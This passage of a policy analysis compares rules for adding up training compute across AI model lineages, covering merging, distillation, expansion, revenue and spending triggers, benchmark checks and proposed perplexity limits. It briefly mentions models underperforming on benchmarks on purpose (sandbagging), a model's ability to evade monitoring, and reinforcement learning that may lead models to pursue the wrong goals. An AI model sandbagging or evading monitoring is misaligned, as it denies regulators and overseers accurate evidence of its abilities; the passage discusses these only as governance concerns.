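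When several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would have the developer report only the best variant in each period, such as six months. This would spare developers many nearly identical reports, but if another company builds on an unreported variant, the regulator's record of the lineage would be missing the new model's parent.

The seven principles of Casper and colleagues cover spending as well as compute. They usually produce the highest totals because they count the compute behind an earlier model's weights and outputs toward the later model's total, unless the earlier model was openly available.

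### Where the rules conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the different purposes of the rules. Erben and colleagues want a rough guide to capability that is easy to calculate, while Casper and colleagues are more concerned with evasion. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting. The European Commission has to follow recital 111 of the AI Act, so it counts a teacher model's compute where the Joint Research Centre study would not.

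#### Abandoned branches

The three texts other than the seven principles broadly agree that abandoned branches should not count, but for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum says the final model does not explicitly include information from such branches. Erben and colleagues compare abandoned branches to earlier research, from which everyone learns. The European Commission leaves out experiments only if they improved the model solely through what humans learned from them.

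Suppose a developer starts with a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains ten branches from it with 10^24 FLOP each, and uses a program to select the branch with the best test score. The model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the nine rejected branches do not count, and 1.6 × 10^25 if they do, which is above the EU's main threshold. The Commission's exclusion does not clearly apply, because no human needs to learn anything from the rejected branches.

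Choosing among ten branches also resembles selecting synthetic data, where the Commission counts discarded samples too, so by the same logic a developer should count all ten. The developer could reply that the discarded samples were at least part of the process that produced the training data, while nothing in the final weights comes from a rejected branch. The annex does not specify which view is right. It would be reasonable to count rejected branches when automatic selection is a regular part of training, but not when staff try an idea and abandon it.

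#### Small omissions

The 20% rule is safe enough for a single developer. If the developer leaves out almost a fifth of the true total, a model reported at just under 10^25 FLOP could have at most about 1.25 × 10^25. The rule is much riskier if each company in a lineage applies it separately. Suppose a base model has 6 × 10^24 FLOP and five companies in turn add 1.4 × 10^24 each. The first company's work is 19% of the total, so it could leave that work out and pass on the original figure of 6 × 10^24. Each later company would then make the same calculation. The true total would reach 1.3 × 10^25 while the reported total stayed at 6 × 10^24.

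Erben and colleagues apply the 20% limit to all omitted items together, which should prevent this. But a company can respect a combined limit only if earlier companies told it what they had left out. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance has the same weakness, though many more companies would have to use it to leave out as much compute.

#### What counts as an operation

Recomputation can produce a large difference between two honest estimates. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula would appear as 1.2 × 10^25 in a log of everything the chips did. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum would accept the lower figure, but an inspector with only the hardware log would need evidence of how much recomputation the developer used.

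Erben and colleagues suggest a more doubtful adjustment for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. They suggest that the factor of six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which they calculated by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduced energy use in one comparison. But the formula counts operations, not energy. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would only roughly halve the count. With the suggested factor, a run of 10^26 FLOP under the usual formula would count as about 2.7 × 10^24. The adjustment is also hard to reconcile with the study's own recommendation to count all operations equally regardless of precision.

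### Merged models

Merging produces one new set of weights from several old ones, often by averaging them. When a developer averages checkpoints from a single run, Erben and colleagues would count only the training added between one checkpoint and the next, so the total is the same as for ordinary training. For models specialised on different data, they apply the same rule as for other branches and count a shared base once.

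Adding the distinct compute behind two merged models can make the result look more capable than it is, because merging does not usually double their abilities. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that a strict count could discourage a useful technique that some developers already use routinely. Even so, adding the distinct compute is easier to justify than any discount, because a discount would depend on how well the merger worked, which nobody knows in advance.

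The base's compute can be counted once only if the merged models started from the same base. Suppose two companies offer specialist models with totals of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, and a third company merges them. If both started from the same base of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 10^25 FLOP. If they started from different bases, it is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The third company cannot work out the correct figure from the two totals alone.

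### Models assembled from trained parts

A developer can also combine several trained models as separate parts, called experts, of a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten experts trained with 10^25 FLOP each count as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

They recommend counting only the compute of an assembled model's largest part. They argue that such a model, like a group of separate models that take turns answering, mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence that this was becoming common or that it made training more efficient, and they suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if that changes.

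The table shows how much compute the rule can leave out. In each case, the developer joins ten experts, each with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training of the whole model uses negligible compute. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| How the ten experts began | Sum of distinct work | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Each from its own random weights | 90 | 9 |
| All from one base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 27 | 9 |

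Counting only the largest part would put both models below the EU's main threshold, although one used nine times that amount of compute in total. The comparison with separate models is also weak when the developer trains the assembled model as a whole, since the parts then learn to work together. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, a jointly trained result counts as one model with the compute of all its parts. The Commission's annex supports the same conclusion because it includes the compute used to produce existing weights that a developer integrates.

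Erben and colleagues themselves would add the totals when a developer fuses a text model and an image model before release. There seems to be little reason to count both of those models in full but only the largest of ten fused text models. The largest-part rule is also weakest for separately trained experts, whose jobs cloud records can rarely link. Even a regulator that found every job would not add them up under this rule. Summing the distinct work seems the better default under the AI Act, because a developer with a high total but modest results can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

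### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model needs less training because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch.

The calculation depends on whether the old parameters keep changing. If the developer freezes them, training skips the two operations per token that would have updated each one, but data still has to pass through them. For D tokens, the added compute is

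C = (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer expands it to 140 billion parameters and trains it on another 5 trillion tokens. If all the parameters are trainable, this adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If only the new half is trainable, it adds 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. Applying the usual formula to the new parameters alone would give 2.1 × 10^24 for this stage, which is too low.

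Pistillo and Villalobos think the AI Act's word "cumulative" probably covers both the original training and the expansion. Under the Commission's later annex this is fairly clear, since expansion starts from existing weights. They also note that even when all the compute is counted, an expanded model can stay below the threshold and still match an ordinary model above it. They therefore suggest lower thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or a cautious 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest compute savings.

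The evidence for the cautious figures is thin. The 76% saving comes from DeiT-B, an image model. In the same experiments, the saving was 39% for one small language model and 60% for another, which would imply EU thresholds nearer 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. All of these models were far smaller than those the law covers. Better data and better algorithms also save compute, and regulators do not set separate thresholds for them. It would be simpler to count the original model in full and lower the general threshold when training becomes more efficient.

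### One lineage, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains two branches from it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. It merges the branches and trains the result by reinforcement learning with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer's own private teacher model, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, generated some of the branches' training text, which took 10^24 FLOP. The table adds up the lineage's compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

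| Part of the lineage | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two branches | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running the teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **13** | **13** | **14** | **54** |

The largest record for any one stage of the model's own training is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's main threshold. All four totals are above that threshold and below the American one, so the choice of rules would not change the model's legal status in either place. It could change the status of a model with a slightly smaller lineage. If every amount were a quarter lower, the total would be below the EU threshold under the study's rules, at 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP, but above it under the Commission's rules, at 1.05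 × 10^25, and under the principles of Casper and colleagues, at 4.05 × 10^25.

The Frontier Model Forum's values for teachers are zero because its brief doesn't mention them, but another reader might include them. The brief is also unclear about whether to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. If two thirds of the compute in that stage went into making them, counting only parameter updates would give 1.1 × 10^25 instead of 1.3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would clearly include the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state.

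The total also depends on how the developer joins the branches. If it used them as two experts instead of averaging them, the largest-part rule would count 8 × 10^24 for the bigger expert and 3 × 10^24 for the later training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, though the developer had done just as much work. Adding the totals of the two branches would count the base twice and give 1.9 × 10^25, before including the teacher.

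Openness makes the biggest difference under the principles of Casper and colleagues. If unrelated companies had released both the base and the teacher openly, the developer would count only the compute used for the branches, for the reinforcement learning and for running the teacher. Its total would fall from 5.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24, the only one of the four totals below the EU's threshold.

None of this determines who has to report the total when several companies do the work. Suppose one company trains the base, two others each make a branch, and a fourth merges the branches and does the reinforcement learning. Each branch takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly a third of the base's compute, so neither branch developer exceeds the limit under the one-third rule. The fourth company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a third of the base's compute but less than a third of the merged model's 10^25.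 So whether anyone must notify the Commission depends on which model counts as the original, and the guidelines leave that open.

### Links that a developer leaves out

A correct rule for adding up compute still gives the wrong total if a developer omits an ancestor model. Researchers have begun to look for signs of ancestry in finished models, which could help a regulator notice the omission.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a score for how likely it is that one model descends from another. In tests with image data, the score fell with each round of fine-tuning but remained useful after several rounds. It made little difference whether the new data came from the same field as the old. The method may work better for large general models, which usually keep most of what they have learned when fine-tuned. But it becomes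 less certain as the chain of models gets longer, and regulators most need help with long chains.

Distillation can leave a trace too. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and twelve later models that other developers built on them. Its measure is positive when a model's responses are more like the teacher's than the base model's were. All fourteen models scored positive on both sets of test questions. The trace was stronger than in the distilled parent for seven of the twelve later models on one set and three on the other.

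This suggests that a regulator could sometimes identify a teacher two steps back, even if the company in between never mentioned it. But all fourteen models were known descendants of R1, so the result shows that the method rarely misses a real link, not how often it would falsely link an unrelated model. Both methods can show that an arrow is missing from the graph, but neither estimates how much compute it represents, so someone still has to find that out.

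### Records to pass on with the weights

It would be much easier if every developer handed on a record of the lineage together with the weights. To apply any of the four sets of rules, the next company would need roughly the following:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A hash of the weights | Ties the record to one particular model |
| Each ancestor's hash and own compute | Lets a later developer count shared ancestors once |
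| The type of each link | Separates inherited weights from the use of outputs |
| Both compute estimates, with method and assumptions | Lets a regulator check the figures |
| Each teacher's name and the tokens it generated, including discarded ones | Gives the compute used to run the teacher |
| Items left out, with their size | Stops small omissions from building up |
| The company responsible for each stage, with release date and licence | Shows whether exceptions for open models apply |

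The list might have to be longer for distilled models. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that verifying a student model requires documentation of where the teacher's training data came from and exactly how the developer distilled the student. A developer that bought the teacher's answers from a closed online service could document its own method and the number of tokens, but not the teacher's training history.

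Erben and colleagues list documents that a developer should keep for regulators, covering the chips used in each phase, their utilisation, the length of training, the model's architecture and the method of estimation. These are enough to check the compute of one training run, but the list doesn't include the model's ancestors. A regulator could therefore verify each run in a lineage without knowing that the runs belonged together.

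The EU's documentation duties do not fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer prepares one file for the authorities, which includes computing resources and energy use, and another for companies that build the model into their own products. The second file covers the model's intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data, but the FAQ does not list compute among its contents. A base developer can therefore meet its duties without giving the next company the compute figure it needs.

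The EU's public list of models with systemic risk is of little use for tracing a model's ancestors, because it leaves out models below the threshold. The base model in the lineage above, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would not normally appear on it. The AI Office has begun to send formal requests for information, so it could instead ask each company for its part of the record. But the base model's developer would have had no duty to prepare the file if it had released the model under a qualifying open-source licence.

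## Legal triggers that do not depend on one model's total

Splitting a model's training helps a developer avoid a legal duty only where that duty depends on adding up the compute used in each part. A law could instead base duties on something that splitting doesn't change, such as the developer's size, its research budget or the abilities of the finished model. California, New York and the EU already use such triggers, although the two states use them only in combination with a compute threshold.

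### Revenue tests

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report on each new frontier model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, including, according to Cooley, publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

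Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales, but the clause does not add up affiliates' compute. Suppose three subsidiaries of one group train a model in turn, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. As in a chain of modifiers, probably none of them would be a frontier developer in California, so the group's revenue would not matter. New York could try to treat the three as one person.

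The table shows how the two conditions combine for four invented companies.

| Company | Revenue with affiliates | Most compute used on one model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research subsidiary of a software group | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Large frontier developer |
| Start-up living on investors' money | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer |
| Developer of five separate models | $5 billion | 9 × 10^25 FLOP on each | Not covered |
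| Bank that fine-tunes an open model | $20 billion | 10^22 FLOP | Not covered |

The revenue test therefore only sorts companies that have already passed the compute threshold. It also lags, since a company whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 keeps its lighter duties until January 2028.

Crossing the threshold once seems to make a company a frontier developer permanently, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Splitting the training of later models would then let the company avoid the reports on those models, but not the duties that apply to the company as a whole. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A law based only on each model's total would miss these models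 even if no training were split.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement listing their corporate names and certain beneficial owners, and to renew it at least every two years. This should help the state link affiliated companies, but only after one of them has crossed the threshold. Fines are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A large company therefore has little reason to split its training elaborately to avoid these laws, but it also risks little by doing so. Congress could also override both laws, as the White House urged it to do with state AI laws in March 2026.

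### Regulating developers by their research spending

Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid disputes over which compute belongs to which model. A company-wide total would include compute from every cloud account, abandoned training branch and unreleased teacher model. Pausing a run or handing it to another internal team would not lower that total, except by moving some of the compute into another year.

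New York's original act counted spending on computing, but only for frontier models. A broader test could count everything a company spends on computing for research and development, which is much more than it spends on training the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026) compare the two amounts for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

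| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from their stock market listing documents. They estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, the chips' utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each year's spending with models released up to a quarter later.

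These shares are rough estimates. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on a video model whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out that model family would lower the company's share to about 12%. The shares also measure dollars rather than computing operations, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. If OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17.5% of its computing operations instead of 9.6%.

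Even so, a regulator should expect a company's research bill to be four to ten times larger than the cost of its declared training runs. An undeclared stage of training would be hard to notice in a gap that size, because the developer could describe it as an experiment. A trigger based on the whole bill avoids this problem. A threshold of $100 million a year would cover all three companies however they divided their training.

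A $500 million revenue threshold would miss small firms and open collaborations. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so a start-up can pay for a frontier run with investors' money while its revenue is far below the threshold. A spending test would catch that start-up, but not a chain of developers that each spend a few million dollars modifying the same model. A network of volunteers may have no financial accounts, or no legal entity to keep them. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, and California has no equivalent exemption.

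Companies that follow the leaders may also need to spend less, because they can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and other companies' models, and so skip many experiments. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

It would therefore be better to add company thresholds to model thresholds than to replace them, so that crossing either is enough. Splitting would then be pointless for the largest developers, and regulators could focus on tracing the model lineages of smaller ones. However, unless the law defined the relevant spending carefully, the rules would also cover some companies that spend a lot on harmless research, such as drug discovery.

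### Cost thresholds

A law can also set a threshold on the cost of training one model. Erben and colleagues consider this feasible but see little advantage in it, since cost is largely compute multiplied by its price. A developer can split the cost in the same way as the compute. If training a model costs $80 million, dividing the training into four equal jobs brings each one to about $20 million.

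Differing price estimates make the figure less certain. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and the rental prices above. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million to $56 million on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It is also unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

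Compute also gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a budget that buys 10^26 operations today would buy about 2.5 × 10^26 in three years. This matters most where a law covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. With a fixed limit of $100 million, the cost condition would gradually exempt models that the compute condition was meant to cover.

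A cost threshold would give more weight to reinforcement learning than a compute threshold does, an advantage that Erben and colleagues do not mention. Reinforcement learning often adds more capability per operation than pre-training, but it uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts. If pre-training runs at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 12.5%, each reinforcement learning operation costs twice as much. A cost threshold would also count payments for a rival model's answers, which is one reason Casper and colleagues favour such a threshold. It seems most useful as an alternative trigger, so that a model above either the cost or the compute threshold is covered.

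### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and number of users.

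This power means developers gain less from splitting training, because the Commission does not need to reconstruct a model's history if its abilities are plain. Erben and colleagues also use it to answer the objection that small models keep improving. They argue that regulators need not lower the threshold every time algorithms get better, since they can designate the few smaller models that matter.

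However, designation cannot fully replace the threshold. Like other judgements based on behaviour, it comes too late to provide early notice, and the burden of proof falls on the Commission instead of the developer. The standard is also high, because the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model quietly trained to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in several stages could be well behind the frontier by late 2026. The Commission would then have trouble designating it, though such a model would also be less likely to be dangerous.

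A law could also use fixed benchmark scores as triggers, but Erben and colleagues warn that developers can make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The model a regulator tests may also differ from the one customers use. Combining many benchmarks into one score would help with the narrowness of individual tests but would do little about sandbagging. A developer that sells its model has some reason not to sandbag, since customers read the same scores.

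### Models that perform too well for their declared compute

Regulators can also use benchmark results to check declared compute. Prediction error helps predict benchmark scores, so Erben and colleagues propose using scaling laws in reverse. A regulator would fit a curve to models whose compute figures it trusts, use it to estimate a new model's compute from its score, and investigate if the estimate is far above the declared figure. This method needs no access to chips or code, and it works however the developer divided the training.

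The difficulty is that better methods look just like hidden compute. On the regulator's curve, a model's apparent compute is

apparent compute = declared compute × h × g^t × d

Here h is the ratio of true to declared compute, g is the yearly improvement in algorithms, t is the age of the curve in years, and d is the saving from distillation. The table uses g = 3 and d = 2.5, as in earlier examples. Each model's declared total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

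| Model | Factor | Apparent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a curve one year old | 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Honest and distilled, with a current curve | 2.5 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Honest and distilled, with a curve one year old | 7.5 | 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Half of the true compute undeclared, with a current curve | 2 | 10^25 FLOP |

The only dishonest developer looks the least suspicious. A developer that declared only the last of four equal stages would understate its compute by a factor of four, which is no more than the efficiency gain from about fifteen months of algorithmic progress.

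Anthropic's disclosure shows how a regulator could mistake efficient training for hidden compute. Faisal writes that outsiders had assumed the company's models took far more compute than they did, so a regulator who trusted those estimates would have suspected Anthropic of hiding the difference.

Regulators can reduce false alarms by updating the curve often, or by comparing a model with earlier ones from the same developer, which probably used similar methods. But a curve fitted to developers' declarations will be wrong if many developers under-report. Erben and colleagues know of no affordable evidence on algorithmic efficiency at frontier scale, so they raise the possibility of paying for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure the effect. They also note that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even a very good result is weak evidence of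 a violation.

### What reasoning training does to a total

A compute threshold counts every operation equally, though some kinds of training improve a model much more than others. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that most frontier AI laws assume that more advanced abilities come from larger pre-training runs. Developers now also train models to reason at length before answering, mainly through reinforcement learning.

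Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Part of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning when answering. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's training compute.

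If a base model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, further training that adds 10% brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's main threshold, while adding 20% brings it to 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. In both cases, most of the compute is used before the largest jump in ability, so the stage a regulator would most want to know about can be the smallest item in the records and the easiest to leave out.

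In 2024 and early 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI, while compute for pre-training was growing four to five times a year. At those rates, a stage that starts with a tenth of pre-training's compute would catch up in roughly five months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the total would by then distort it far more than at the start. Counting it in full makes the total more complete but not a much better guide to a model's ability, because nobody knows how the effects of the different stages combine.

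Training compute totals don't reflect all of a model's abilities. Epoch AI mentions Claude Code, which gives a Claude model tools for writing software and makes it much more useful without further training. Epoch AI therefore suggests supplementing compute thresholds with tests and with rules for particular uses.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not depend on how much compute a developer used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of n tokens,

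log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. This is the same as the model's average loss. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. He expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These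 are proposals for agreements between companies, and no law uses perplexity as a threshold.

A limit based on a base model's perplexity would remove much of the reason for splitting pre-training. An evaluator could measure perplexity on the finished base model, and the result would not depend on how many training runs or cloud companies the developer used. It would also reflect what a student model learned from a teacher model during pre-training. But the evaluator would need the version from before reinforcement learning. A company that continues training someone else's model may not have that version, so the base developer would have to keep it or pass on a trustworthy measurement.

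#### What the measure misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He considers the most serious to be that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures Faisal reported, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

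| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pre-training had barely improved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on perplexity than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but that OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore be more informative now than Kaplan's comparison suggests.

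Ivanov makes a broader estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by fitting the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights to their release dates and their base models' perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

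#### Gaming and comparison

Kaplan also argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but subtler cases might be unclear even to them, such as a developer with good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

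Even if no company games the measure, companies' log-perplexities aren't directly comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's critical range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

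Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to pursue the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a limit, provided a competent outsider enforces it. They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, which could lead to a sudden jump if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

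Kaplan would track loss and three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Splitting a training run would do little to change these three, because the first two would apply to a finished model whatever its lineage and the third to a developer as a whole. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. The measures would work only for companies that let the auditors in, and a developer that has hidden part of its training is unlikely to do that voluntarily.
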